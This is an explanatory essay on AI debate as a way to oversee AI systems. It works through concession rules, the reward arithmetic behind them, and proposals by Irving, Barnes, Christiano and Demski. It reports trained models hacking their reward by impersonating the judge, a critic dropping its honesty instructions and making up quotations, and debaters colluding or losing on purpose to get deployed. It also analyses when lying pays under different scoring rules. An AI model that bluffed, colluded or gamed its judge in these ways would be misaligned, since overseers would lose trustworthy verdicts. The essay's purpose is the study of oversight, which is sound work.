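# Conceding in AI Debate: When a Debater Should Give Up, and What Reward Makes It Rational

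## Debate between AI systems and what it means to concede

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers a person cannot check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict determines each debater's reward in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the basic game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not have found the flaw in an answer can still recognise it once an opponent points it out.

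Developers train models partly by having someone score their answers, but the scores become much less informative when the answers are too advanced for the scorer to judge. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect this problem with systems that match or exceed human ability on a wide range of tasks, and they examine debate as a remedy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reproduced the problem on a small scale at Google DeepMind. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model's approval as its only reward, and approval rose while accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. When the team added an opponent that argued against each solution, the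 judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only modestly, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model that learned from the true answers.

### One round

Suppose a town clerk wants to know whether the town can leave its waste-collection contract this year without paying a penalty. The contract is ninety pages long and the clerk has ten minutes. Debater A answers yes, debater B answers no, and they take turns making short statements. A quotes clause 14, which lets either party leave on sixty days' notice. B quotes clause 31, which suspends clause 14 for the first three years, and the contract is two years old. A replies that clause 31 binds only the contractor. B quotes the clause's opening words, "neither party". The clerk decides that B is right, so B receives a reward of 1 and A receives −1.

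The clerk has read two clauses out of ninety pages. Irving and colleagues think this can be enough to judge an answer, because the full case for it is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and two strong opponents will steer the debate down the branch where the answer is weakest. After training, users can take the answers without running the debate.

Rewards can also depend on how confident the judge is, instead of only on who wins. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, if the judge is 75 per cent sure of A's answer, A gains a little and B loses a little. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times and gave each side its share of the votes as a reward, so a six-to-two split gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.25.

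### What "rational" means for a trained model

In the example, A had the text of clause 31 and misdescribed it anyway. This was rational under win-or-lose scoring, because a bluff that works one time in twenty gets more reward on average than an admission that always loses. "Rational" here means only that training will favour the behaviour, since training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses, as with the rewards of 1 and −1 above. (Kenton and colleagues' two shares add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change how to play.) An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Self-play is training in which copies of one model take both sides, so the opponent improves along with the debater. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of debate both sides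 tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play will come close to one. They also warn that self-play might not, because two honest debaters could lose the skill of exposing lies through lack of practice, and lying would then be rewarded again.

The best evidence that reward outweighs instructions comes from the Google DeepMind experiment. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to be an "Honest Broker", explaining the decisive error if there was one and otherwise confirming the solution, but they rewarded it by the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. The critic frequently conceded early in training and rarely did by the end. A different prompt, which told it never to suggest that a solution was correct, led to the same behaviour. By the end of training the solver was right on roughly three problems in four, so a critic that followed the Honest Broker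 prompt would have confirmed most solutions. The critic instead objected to skipped steps and ambiguous wording in the problem. Inability probably does not explain this, since a critic rewarded for correct classification in a separate run learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Kenton and colleagues relied on a partly automated reading of transcripts and give no rate of concession, so it is clearer that concessions became rarer than by how much.

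### Four acts called conceding

Debater A could have given way in several ways after B produced clause 31, and the literature calls all of them conceding.

A could have resigned, which means giving up the whole debate and letting B win. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay that proposes a different way of scoring debates, a debater resigns by making "I concede" its entire turn. Irving and colleagues likewise let a debate end when one side expects no further statement to change the judge's mind. A resignation alone doesn't show whether A has come to think that B is right or only expects to lose.

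A could instead have granted that clause 31 blocks the ordinary exit, and then argued that missed collections give the town a separate way out under clause 22. This would be a partial concession, because A would still be defending its answer. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), which deals with AI agents that dispute scientific hypotheses, contains a workable test for partial concessions. A judging model splits each critique into separate demands and labels the reply to each one as answered, conceded, partial or dropped. A reply concedes a demand if it withdraws, corrects or downgrades the claim. The label "partial" does not mean a partial concession, but a reply that engages with the demand and leaves some of it unmet. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* includes a real example of a partial concession. In a note added after a discussion in the comments, the writer concedes having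 given little argument for the essay's scoring scheme, but insists on a weaker assumption than the one the commenter suggested.

How much a partial concession hurts a debater depends on the rules. Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater win by exposing a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments, even if all the others stand. Under that rule, a debater that withdraws one of its own arguments may lose the whole debate, but it loses nothing by granting a true and harmless remark by its opponent.

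A critic, whose job is to find fault, concedes when it declines to object. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use a format in which one model proposes an answer and a critic states whether it agrees. A debater can also concede by staying silent. In a game that Irving and colleagues devised, the debaters see a picture, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel. If one debater states the colour of a pixel and the other could expose a lie by revealing it but does not, the second debater has in effect admitted that the claim is true. This inference is good because the objection would be easy to make and would settle the matter. It is much weaker when objecting takes more space. Kenton and colleagues limited their critic to between 50 and 150 words, so it may leave out an error it has seen. In their second prompt, they also instructed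 a critic that found no error to tell the judge which part of the solution deserved the closest look, which let it avoid both objecting and conceding.

Finally, A could have adopted B's answer and argued for "no" itself. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a protocol around this move. At each turn, each system either keeps its current answer or adopts its opponent's, and the exchange ends when they agree. The paper defines standard debate as the case in which neither system may switch, so neither can concede. Adoption goes further than resignation because the judge sees both systems arguing for the same answer and has no dispute to examine.

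### Why let debaters concede

Concession saves the judge's time, which is scarce if the judge is a person. In the honest equilibrium that *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes, debaters say only what they believe and concede as soon as they have no honest reply, so debates end very quickly. Continuing past that point also gives the losing side more chances to confuse the judge.

Partial concessions also help by showing where the real dispute lies. Jiang and colleagues call this the crux, meaning the premise, inference or subquestion that the disagreement depends on. If A grants that clause 31 exists and suspends clause 14, the clerk only has to decide whom it binds. Judging accuracy on expert-level questions was 62.1 per cent with Jiang and colleagues' protocol, against 49.2 per cent with standard debate. Freedom to concede cannot explain all of this gain, because the systems were also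 told to seek the truth together. Jiang and colleagues assume that models generally follow their instructions, but the Honest Broker critic stopped following its own once the reward conflicted with them.

A debater that can never gain by conceding also practises defending claims it has reason to think false. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, their critic routinely made up quotations from the solution it was attacking. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that if the game always requires one dishonest player, developers cannot penalise lying directly, even with a tool that detects it inside the network, because the penalty might stop training from making progress. Irving and colleagues would dispute the premise, since their rules let both debaters argue for the same answer and do not force either to lie. That freedom is limited in a game with a single winner, because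 a debater that agrees with its opponent must still beat it on something.

### Surrender and collusion

The most obvious danger is that a debater concedes to a false claim. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. They count such cases as almost certain errors, because they expect a weak judge to accept nearly anything on which two stronger systems agree. In a hypothetical set of 100 debates, a judge would decide 60 correctly if the debaters argued them all to the end. If 70 of them instead end in agreement, 50 on the right answer and 20 on the wrong one, and the judge decides the other 30 with the same 60 per cent accuracy, the number of correct outcomes rises to 68 (50 plus 18). If the 70 agreements split 40 to 30, it falls to 58, which is worse than with no concessions. Conceding therefore helps the judge only if it leads to the truth more often than the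 judge would have reached it in those same debates. When Kenton and colleagues prompted their critic to mislead the judge, it sometimes conceded, early in training, to mathematics that was plainly wrong.

The other danger is collusion, in which debaters raise their rewards by sparing each other's errors. Irving and colleagues consider rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but reject the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the pair could earn the reward with statements that are consistent but all false. Zero-sum scoring removes this incentive, since no deal can raise both rewards, but debaters may have other motives for losing on purpose. BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* gives the example of two models that debate whether a laboratory should deploy them internally. If both want to be deployed, the model arguing "no"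 could agree to lose. Changing the reward for conceding might not remove this motive, because it doesn't come from the score.

### What conceding pays

For any set of rules, then, the thing to ask is what conceding pays compared with arguing on. Write W for the reward for winning, L for the reward for losing, c for the reward for conceding, and p for the debater's chance of winning if it continues. Arguing on is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average, and conceding is the better move when c exceeds this, that is, when

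p < (c − L) / (W − L).

With W = 1 and L = −1, a concession that scores the same as a loss (c = −1) puts the threshold at zero, so a debater with any chance of winning should continue. At c = −0.5, it should concede when its chance of winning is below 25%. At c = 0.5, it should concede even a debate it has a 70% chance of winning. If a concession gives the debater −0.5 and the opponent 0.5, the game stays zero-sum. If the opponent still receives the full 1, the two together earn 0.5 from a concession and 0 from a verdict, which leaves them a surplus to share.

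The p in this formula is the debater's chance of persuading the judge, not its chance of being right. A debater with a false claim and a gullible judge has a high p and should keep arguing, while a debater with a true claim it cannot explain has a low p and should concede. Raising c makes both more willing to concede, regardless of whether their claims are true, so how much it helps depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth.

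## Resignation in the original win-or-lose debate

Irving and colleagues explain their game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice doesn't believe another statement could change the judge's mind, she resigns and the debate ends.

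The judge's confidence would be a poor signal for when to stop the debate. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the two opening answers, having forgotten about the passport, and then sure of Alaska one statement later, not knowing about the expedited service. Only the debaters know which arguments are still to come, so the rule depends on a debater admitting that it has run out.

Alice can't avoid losing by changing her answer. If she had responded to Bali with "Wait, no…Hawaii!", Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue. But they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters should already be using their best arguments. A debater that preferred Hawaii would have opened with it.

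An experiment in the same paper gives some support for this strictness. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two search programs took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the six-pixel games. When the liar named nothing and won on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player won only 74.4 per cent. With four pixels the drop was larger, from 85.2 to 59.7 per cent. A liar clearly gains from being able to change its story. However, the rule against switching also punishes a move from a false answer to the true one, which neither program ever tried to make. If Alice realises halfway through that Bali is better and says so, she is penalised as much as if she had been beaten.

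### What resigning pays

With rewards of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, the expected reward for arguing on is 2p − 1, where p is again the debater's chance of winning. Resigning gives a reward of −1, so a debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning would be exchanging an expected −0.8 for a certain −1. Arguing on is therefore better than resigning unless the debater has no chance of winning, in which case the two are equal.

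The difference in average score between continuing and resigning is 2p, which is very small in hopeless positions. A model that resigned whenever its chance of winning was 1 per cent would lose only 0.02 per debate on average. Training might take a long time to remove this habit, although the scores would give the model no reason to develop it.

This calculation treats resignation as an automatic loss. Irving and colleagues don't give resignation a separate score, so it could also mean resting one's case, where the debater stops talking and the judge decides on the statements so far. A debater would then willingly stop once it had nothing helpful to add, and might prefer to stop if another statement would give its opponent something to attack. This would shorten debates, but it is hardly a concession, because a debater that stops while defending a false claim still wins if the judge misreads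 the evidence.

Win-or-lose rewards remain a standard assumption. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) presents a formal model in which an uninformed decision-maker hears two better-informed agents. Each agent argues for one course of action and wants only to win. The facts limit which arguments an agent can make, but an agent with the worse option still has no reason to say that it is worse.

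In a comment under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who works on debate for AI safety, discusses a format in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and a judge decides. He thinks conceding makes no sense in that format without some reward for it. The arithmetic above supports him on outright resignation, but some smaller admissions raise p, which win-or-lose scoring already rewards.

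### Admissions that help a debater win

Suppose a debater has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and conceding one true point would raise this to 50 per cent by making the judge trust the debater more. Its expected reward would rise from −0.2 to 0 without any separate reward for the concession. Bob's reply about expedited service is a partial concession of this kind. He accepts that the judge has no passport yet and disputes only whether that matters.

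Liars can use the same tactic. In the one-pixel game, where the hidden picture shows either a cat or a dog, Irving and colleagues imagine Alice truthfully saying that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, can't admit that it is an eye, so he accepts that it is green and says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob's admission kept him in the debate for another turn but gave Alice a fact to use against him.

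Bob gives up even less when he tacitly concedes by not revealing his pixel. He gets no reward for this and doesn't need one, since revealing the pixel would only prove Alice right. In informal trials with people, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play.

They also suggest a rule that would give debaters a reason to admit a weak point before an opponent attacks it. Some arguments combine several pieces of weak evidence, and an opponent could unfairly defeat them by attacking the weakest piece. Under the rule, debaters must state their confidence in each point, and an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

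A debater can also agree with its opponent from the start, since the rules allow both to open with the same answer, but they don't provide for a draw. If the judge then tossed a coin, or if the rules added a draw worth 0, Bob should copy Alice's answer whenever his best alternative had less than an even chance of winning. His expected reward for agreeing at the opening would be 0, whereas giving up one statement later gives him −1. If the judge instead picked whoever argued better for the shared answer, Bob would still have to compete to win. If agreeing gave both debaters more than 0, they could agree on a lie, a risk the paper warns about when both sides are rewarded.

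OpenAI later made partial concession a formal move. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates OpenAI ran between people in the second half of 2019, mostly about short but confusing physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each round, both made an argument of two to four claims and objected to the other's argument. Each then had to "cede or challenge" every objection they received. A ceded objection became part of the debater's own argument, while a challenged one could become the subject of the next round, and the winner of that round won the whole debate.

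Challenging an objection therefore makes the whole debate depend on that one point. A debater should cede if it is more likely to win with the objection added to its argument than to win a round about the objection. Suppose an honest debater would have an 88 per cent chance of winning after ceding a minor objection and an 80 per cent chance after challenging it. It should cede, even though it would probably win the challenge.

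This makes a ceded objection hard for the judge to interpret. Barnes and colleagues told judges that if a debate ended with every objection ceded, they should assume they would more likely than not have accepted each one as valid. In the example, the judge would have accepted the objection only one time in five. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instruction was wrong, for a similar reason. A dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better chance of succeeding, and its honest opponent may find it safer to cede. They had no replacement for the instruction, because the right way to read a ceded objection depends on how debaters decide what to cede, which depends on how the judge will read it.

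The human debaters could also take back earlier moves, but only when an opponent answered a cross-examination question in an unexpected way. The debate could then return to the round that the question was about, and the questioner could argue differently from there. This carried no penalty, whereas Alice's switch to Hawaii would have lost her the debate. The rule was meant to stop opponents from adjusting their meaning as they went along, and it gave nobody a reason to admit an error.

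### Charging for each turn

A penalty for speaking can make even resignation rational. If a debater has probability p of winning and another turn carries a penalty of k, arguing on has an expected reward of 2p − 1 − k. Resigning gives −1, so it is better when k exceeds 2p. With a penalty of 0.1, a debater should resign when its chance of winning is below 5 per cent, and with a penalty of 0.2, when it is below 10 per cent. If the debater expects to need several more turns, the penalties add up and it should resign at a higher chance of winning.

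The 2018 rules contain no such fee, but Barnes and Christiano introduced something close to it in *Debate update*. Dishonest debaters could return to the same question repeatedly, so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could assess. Under the new rule, both debaters state at the end of each round whether they will give up a small part of their score for another round. If only one is willing, that debater gives up the points and chooses which part of the argument to examine next. If both are willing, one is chosen at random to do so, and if neither is, the debate ends.

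Refusing to pay for another round isn't the same as resigning, since the judge still gives a verdict. Under win-or-lose rewards, a debater should pay only if another round would raise its chance of winning by more than k/2, so a debater that is certain to win will refuse, as will one that is certain to lose. In the same comment, Elasky recommends these payments against critics that save their best objection for the last turn, because the other side could then pay to reply.

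A penalty for each round discourages hopeless arguments, but it can also make an honest debater concede when it is right and can't show why. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a number so large that finding its factors is impractical. An honest debater can prove that the number has prime factors without finding any. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. It can guess and go on to another round, but it will face the same problem over a smaller range. With a penalty each time, it may well give up first.

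Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge. The less obvious versions are more worrying, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

A smaller problem is who receives the fee. If nobody does, both debaters can reduce their fees by ending the debate early, and the game is no longer zero-sum. Giving the fee to the opponent would keep the game zero-sum without changing the threshold of 2p.

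### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues do propose one kind of admission that the judge should reward. A debater should be able to win by admitting ignorance if it successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. Without this option, it would have to offer an answer even when a question is too hard for the debaters or would take too long to settle. Alice could argue, for example, that nobody can confidently choose between Bali and Alaska because they are too different. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that she couldn't match with a comparable advantage of Alaska.

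Without this burden of proof, a debater could plead ignorance on every question and win. The paper shows how the proof might work when the question is who wins a long board game and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to settle. The debaters play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that a short debate can answer the question. If he doesn't, Alice has justified her claim. She can't justify it just by pointing out that long games are possible. Legal games of Go can last more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games very rarely go beyond 400.

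Alice claims that Bob doesn't know the answer either, so she isn't conceding to him. If she persuades the judge, she gets the full reward of 1, whereas resigning would have given her −1. The proposal therefore makes it rational for a debater to give up her own answer only when her opponent's answer is also in doubt, so Alice can't use it when Bob is right.

The reward also has to be hard enough to earn. If the best strategy were to argue that nobody can be certain of anything, debate would be useless, but developers would notice. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice answers when she should have admitted ignorance and Bob can't win by pointing this out.

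### Gambling when behind

A losing debater has a reason to take risks. Irving and colleagues compare it to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight. This lowers the player's expected final score but raises the chance of winning, and only winning counts. In a debate, the gamble might be a useful search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, or it might be a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" suggests that the judge could give Alice a score from −1 to 1 and Bob the negative of it, which keeps the game zero-sum. Suppose Alice is slightly behind, and an honest reply would leave her at −0.2. A misleading reply has a 20 per cent chance of raising her score to 0.5, but otherwise Bob exposes it and she falls to −0.9. The misleading reply averages −0.62, so under graded scores she should be honest. If the judge instead just names whoever is ahead as the winner, the honest reply is certain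 to lose and scores −1. The misleading reply wins a fifth of the time and averages −0.6, so Alice does better by misleading the judge.

Graded scores require more information from the judge, and Irving and colleagues are unsure how to ask for it. They point out that inconsistent verdicts can have the same effect as graded scores. If the judge would choose Alice 40 per cent of the time after her honest reply, that reply is worth −0.2 on average, even though each verdict is only a win or a loss. A debater is most tempted to gamble when the judge reliably rules against whoever is slightly behind.

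Barnes and Christiano added a version of graded scoring to their rules after meeting a related problem with probabilities. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and a dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. The dishonest debater looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by how much evidence the outcome gives for one over the other. With logarithmic scores, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, if the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, if it is false. The dishonest debater loses about 0.09 on average, so admitting a 2 per cent chance of being wrong becomes the better strategy.

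Graded scores still don't make resignation worthwhile. If resigning continues to score −1, they make it less attractive, because Alice could get −0.2 by replying honestly and losing narrowly. They do reward her for granting a point when bluffing would lower her score more. To make her give up the whole debate, the rules would have to give resignation its own score.

### A new debater at every step

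A debater that lied in its second statement has a reason to defend the lie in its seventh, because admitting it could lose the debate. Irving and colleagues consider removing this reason by having a new pair of agents compete at each step. The judge sees all the statements and decides which agent won each step. The agent that makes a side's seventh statement then has no stake in that side's second statement, so it can admit that the earlier statement was a lie or a mistake. It may even win its own step by doing so, if the admission is the most useful true thing to say at that point.

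This turn-by-turn scoring is harder for the judge. An amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go, but not which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. Games with more than two players are also harder to solve in theory, and in 2018 the most impressive training results had come from zero-sum self-play. Developers could avoid judging each step by giving every Alice the same score, but that would recreate the two-player game, and the seventh Alice would again have a reason to defend the second one's lie.

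## Scoring each turn so that conceding beats a false rebuttal

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues describe, a new pair of agents would argue each step, so neither would have a stake in earlier lies. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tries to get the same result with only two debaters. He scores each statement separately and adds up the points, so what a debater can gain or lose with its seventh statement doesn't depend on whether it lied in its second.

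Demski calls an explanation that defeats a proposal or an argument a "defeater". He starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would be terrible by a person's own values, there is always some way to explain to that person why. People could then avoid the worst proposals if they had a reliable source of defeaters. An AI system trained simply to argue against proposals wouldn't be one, because it would learn to talk people out of good proposals too, and nobody has a list of genuine defeaters to train it on. Demski's proposal therefore assumes that defeaters have defeaters. If an argument is bad, there is an explanation of what is wrong with it, and if someone answers that explanation with another bad argument, that argument has a defeater too. His main reason is that it's hard to imagine a bad argument whose flaw can't be described.

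A commenter pointed out that even when a flaw has a simple description, the judge may not be able to see that the description fits. Demski needs the description to exist and the judge to be able to see that it fits, but Armstrong's hypothesis gives him at most the description.

### The rule and an example

One debater opens with a proposal, and then the two take turns. After each turn, a person judges the new statement as if nobody will later defeat it. If the statement seems to decisively defeat the previous one, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. An unconvincing statement scores 0, and so does conceding. The debate has some chance of ending after each turn, and it also ends when neither side has more to say.

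In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. AI 1 suggests buying a kitten. AI 2 objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work every day until the money runs out. The judge finds this convincing, so AI 2 has 1 point and AI 1 has −2. AI 1 replies that the person's friend Sally would take the kitten, and that the person's coworkers are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge now sides with AI 1, which brings both debaters to −1. AI 2 concedes, and the debate ends.

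AI 2 would have finished with 0 if it had conceded at the start, so its objection lost it a point overall. That loss doesn't justify arguing further, because another weak objection would raise its score to 0 for one turn and then, if AI 1 answered it, lower it to −2.

AI 1 also finished on −1, although its proposal survived. It lost 2 points to the objection and regained only 1 with its reply. A debater with a good answer therefore loses a point whenever a bad objection briefly convinces the judge, even if the debater then refutes it.

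Each successful rebuttal lowers the pair's total by 1, so two debaters that concede immediately score higher in total than two that argue. Vojtěch Kovařík wants debate to stay zero-sum because debaters might otherwise gain by not pointing out each other's flaws. Demski accepts that his game can resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2. But he doubts that training would produce collusion if it rewarded each statement only for its immediate results. A model that passed up an easy point would get less reward for that statement, even if doing so helped the pair.

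### Why losing one point is too little

Suppose a debater has run out of honest replies but can still think of a lie that would convince the judge. Let p now be the chance that the debate ends straight after this turn, q the chance that the opponent refutes the lie if the debate continues, and L the number of points that a refuted debater loses. On average, the lie is worth

1 − (1 − p)qL.

Conceding is worth 0, so the debater should concede when (1 − p)qL is greater than 1.

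If the opponent refutes every lie (q = 1) and L is also 1, a lie is worth p, which is positive however small p is. With a 10 per cent chance of the debate ending after each turn, the debater gains a point for a lie and loses it again 90 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 0.1. A debater that lies at every turn finishes with 1 point if it has the last word and 0 otherwise. It speaks first in this exchange, so it has the last word about 53 per cent of the time and earns about 0.53 points on average.

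A debater whose lie is refuted ends up no worse off than if it had conceded, so it may as well try lying. The same is true of resignation in the original debate.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* sets L at 2 for this reason. A lie that stands then earns 1, a refuted lie earns −1 overall, and conceding earns 0. Each reply is scored like a small win-or-lose debate, except that conceding doesn't count as a loss. Against an opponent that refutes every lie, lying has an expected score of 2p − 1, so it beats conceding only if the debate has a more than even chance of ending immediately. With p = 0.1, the expected score is −0.8.

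Opponents won't refute every lie. With p = 0.1 and L = 2, a lie that the opponent refutes with probability q is worth 1 − 1.8q, so conceding is better once q exceeds about 0.56. If q is 0.7, the lie is worth −0.26 and the debater should concede. If q is 0.4, the lie is worth 0.28. Being able to reply again later doesn't change the threshold, as long as the probabilities stay the same, because the debater faces the same choice each time.

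These thresholds depend on the actual chance of refutation, which a debater may misjudge. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports overconfidence on both sides of zero-sum debates between language models. A debater that estimates q at 0.4 when it is 0.7 will lie when it should concede, at least until it has lost enough points for training to change this behavior.

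### When an honest debater should concede to a lie

The same penalty, L, applies to a debater that has caught its opponent lying. A true objection earns 1 point, but the opponent may answer with a second lie, which convinces the judge with probability r. The true objection is then worth 1 − (1 − p)rL. With p = 0.1 and L = 2, an honest debater should concede to the lie once r exceeds 0.56. Doubling the penalty to 4 lowers this threshold to 0.28. A larger penalty therefore discourages objecting to lies as well as lying.

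The penalty L must be greater than 1/((1 − p)q) for lying to be a mistake, and less than 1/((1 − p)r) for a true objection to be worth making. Suppose debaters refute lies 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8), and false rebuttals of true objections succeed 30 per cent of the time (r = 0.3). With p = 0.1, any penalty between about 1.4 and 3.7 works, including 2. If the judge is easier to fool and false rebuttals succeed 60 per cent of the time, the upper limit falls to 1.85, and with a penalty of 2 an honest debater should then let the lie pass. If false rebuttals succeed 30 per cent of the time but debaters refute only half of all lies, the lower limit rises to 2.2, so a penalty of 2 is too small to deter lying. If false rebuttals are more likely to succeed than true ones, no penalty works.

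Demski makes a rougher version of this argument. An objection risks 2 points to gain 1, so a debater should object to a lie only if its objection is at least twice as likely to succeed as a false answer to it. By the same reasoning, attacking a true statement is worthwhile only if the attack is more than twice as likely to succeed as a true answer to it. He concludes that the rule somewhat favours honesty if the judge can tell truth from lies with some reliability. But some lies are harder to make convincing than others, and the same penalty applies to all of them. The argument would hold in general only if the easiest lie were twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation, which is a demanding condition.

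A commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* thinks that lies that are easy to tell but hard to refute are common. The commenter's example is the claim that nobody can explain where the universe comes from without God. The claim takes one sentence, but the commenter thinks a proper reply needs a technical account of what makes a hypothesis simple. In a typical street debate, both sides exchange short retorts that sound about equally good. The commenter also imagines someone with a popular-science knowledge of quantum mechanics who has a week to prepare for a mathematical test. Two superintelligent systems offer lessons, one trying to raise the person's score and the other trying to lower it, and the person doesn't know which is which. The commenter expects the person to do poorly because half of what they learned would be subtly wrong.

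Another commenter asks what would happen if each rebuttal took twice as long as the argument it answered. If the first argument takes 10 minutes, the next three statements take 20, 40 and 80, and the judge has to listen for two and a half hours. Each statement sounds convincing and explains why the previous one only seemed right. Demski's assumption could be true in all of these cases, since the bad arguments do have defeaters. But q would still be low, because the judge can't follow the defeaters or doesn't have time for them.

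The value of objecting also depends on the opponent. An honest opponent concedes to a true objection, so the objection earns the full 1 point. Against an opponent that always finds a convincing false answer, the same objection is worth −0.8. A debater that doesn't know which kind it faces may reasonably resign as soon as it can. Demski hopes that honesty will reinforce itself, because if few debaters lie, the others can object to lies without much risk. He recognises that dishonesty can also reinforce itself, because lying becomes safe if refuting lies is difficult and few debaters attempt it. The game may therefore have many equilibria, and he doesn't claim to know how to train models towards the honest one.

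### Demski's exchange with Rohin Shah

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why the scoring shouldn't stay zero-sum. He argued that honesty is already an equilibrium when the judge gives a single verdict at the end. Because Demski assumes that every lie has a defeater, an honest debater can always answer one. If the dishonest debater runs out of lies before the debate ends, the honest debater also gets the last word.

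Demski replied that the losing side has no reason to stop. If there is a convincing false reply to almost anything, each new statement can reverse the judge's opinion, and whoever speaks last wins. A debater with no honest reply left should therefore keep going. Shah thought this applied only to a second debater whose opponent had already taken the honest answer. The first debater could still do no better than tell the truth, and users could take its answer. If both had to answer at the same time, he expected both to be honest.

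Demski accepted that zero-sum debate has an honest equilibrium, but called it extremely weak. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the first debater tells the truth and the second agrees, both get 0. If the second debater instead lies and starts a long exchange, it has an even chance of speaking last and winning, so its average score is also 0. It therefore has no reason to prefer either honesty or lying. This assumes that agreement counts as a tie. If conceding counted as a loss, the second debater would score better on average by lying.

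A zero-sum score for each turn doesn't solve this, because a debater whose lie is refuted still loses no more than the lie gained. Demski pointed out that a debater could be honest until it would have to concede, and lie only then. It would score at least as well as a debater that was always honest, and better if its opponents sometimes failed to refute it. This problem had led him to the penalty of 2.

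Shah answered that the penalty could make things worse. Suppose the first debater lies. The second knows a true objection but also knows the first could defeat it with another lie, so it concedes, whereas under zero-sum scoring it would at least have objected. After the concession, both debaters score 0, just as they would if the first had told the truth and the second had agreed. The judge can't tell the two cases apart either, since each debate is a proposal followed by a concession.

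Demski agreed that this was "really bad". He said his rule would work only if the chance of an opponent finding and using a convincing false reply were below 50 per cent in every case. This is the condition on r worked out above, without the small allowance for the debate ending. He thought it might hold if debaters were already mostly honest, because a liar would then expect another true rebuttal and might prefer to concede. Shah asked what justified assuming that debaters were mostly honest, and Demski said he had no reason to think the assumption was reasonable.

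Shah also argued that no scoring rule could make honesty the only equilibrium if every argument had a convincing defeater. The debaters would learn only that any statement, true or false, could be defeated, so for any honest strategy, another that sometimes lied would do just as well. He expected that either the second debater would concede to whatever the first said, or both would keep producing rebuttals until one got the last word. Shah therefore wanted to assume that at least some honest arguments have no convincing false reply.

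Demski wasn't confident enough to assume this. He preferred to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a convincing reply to anything, because he had no strong reason to think people are hard to manipulate. He assumed only that false replies are harder to find than true ones. But fully skilled players would know all the convincing lies, so his argument is about what debaters learn during training, not about equilibrium. What debaters learn can differ considerably from the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, an experiment with a related debate game, the agents settled into degenerate strategies even though their rewards closely followed the theory.

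This change also weakened the case for the penalty of 2. If false replies are hard to find during training, a losing debater will eventually run out of them under zero-sum scoring too. Demski concluded that his scoring would be useful only in a "pretty weird" situation. In the note he later added to the essay, he explains that if a dishonest debater can argue forever, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, which is a bigger problem than the choice of scores.

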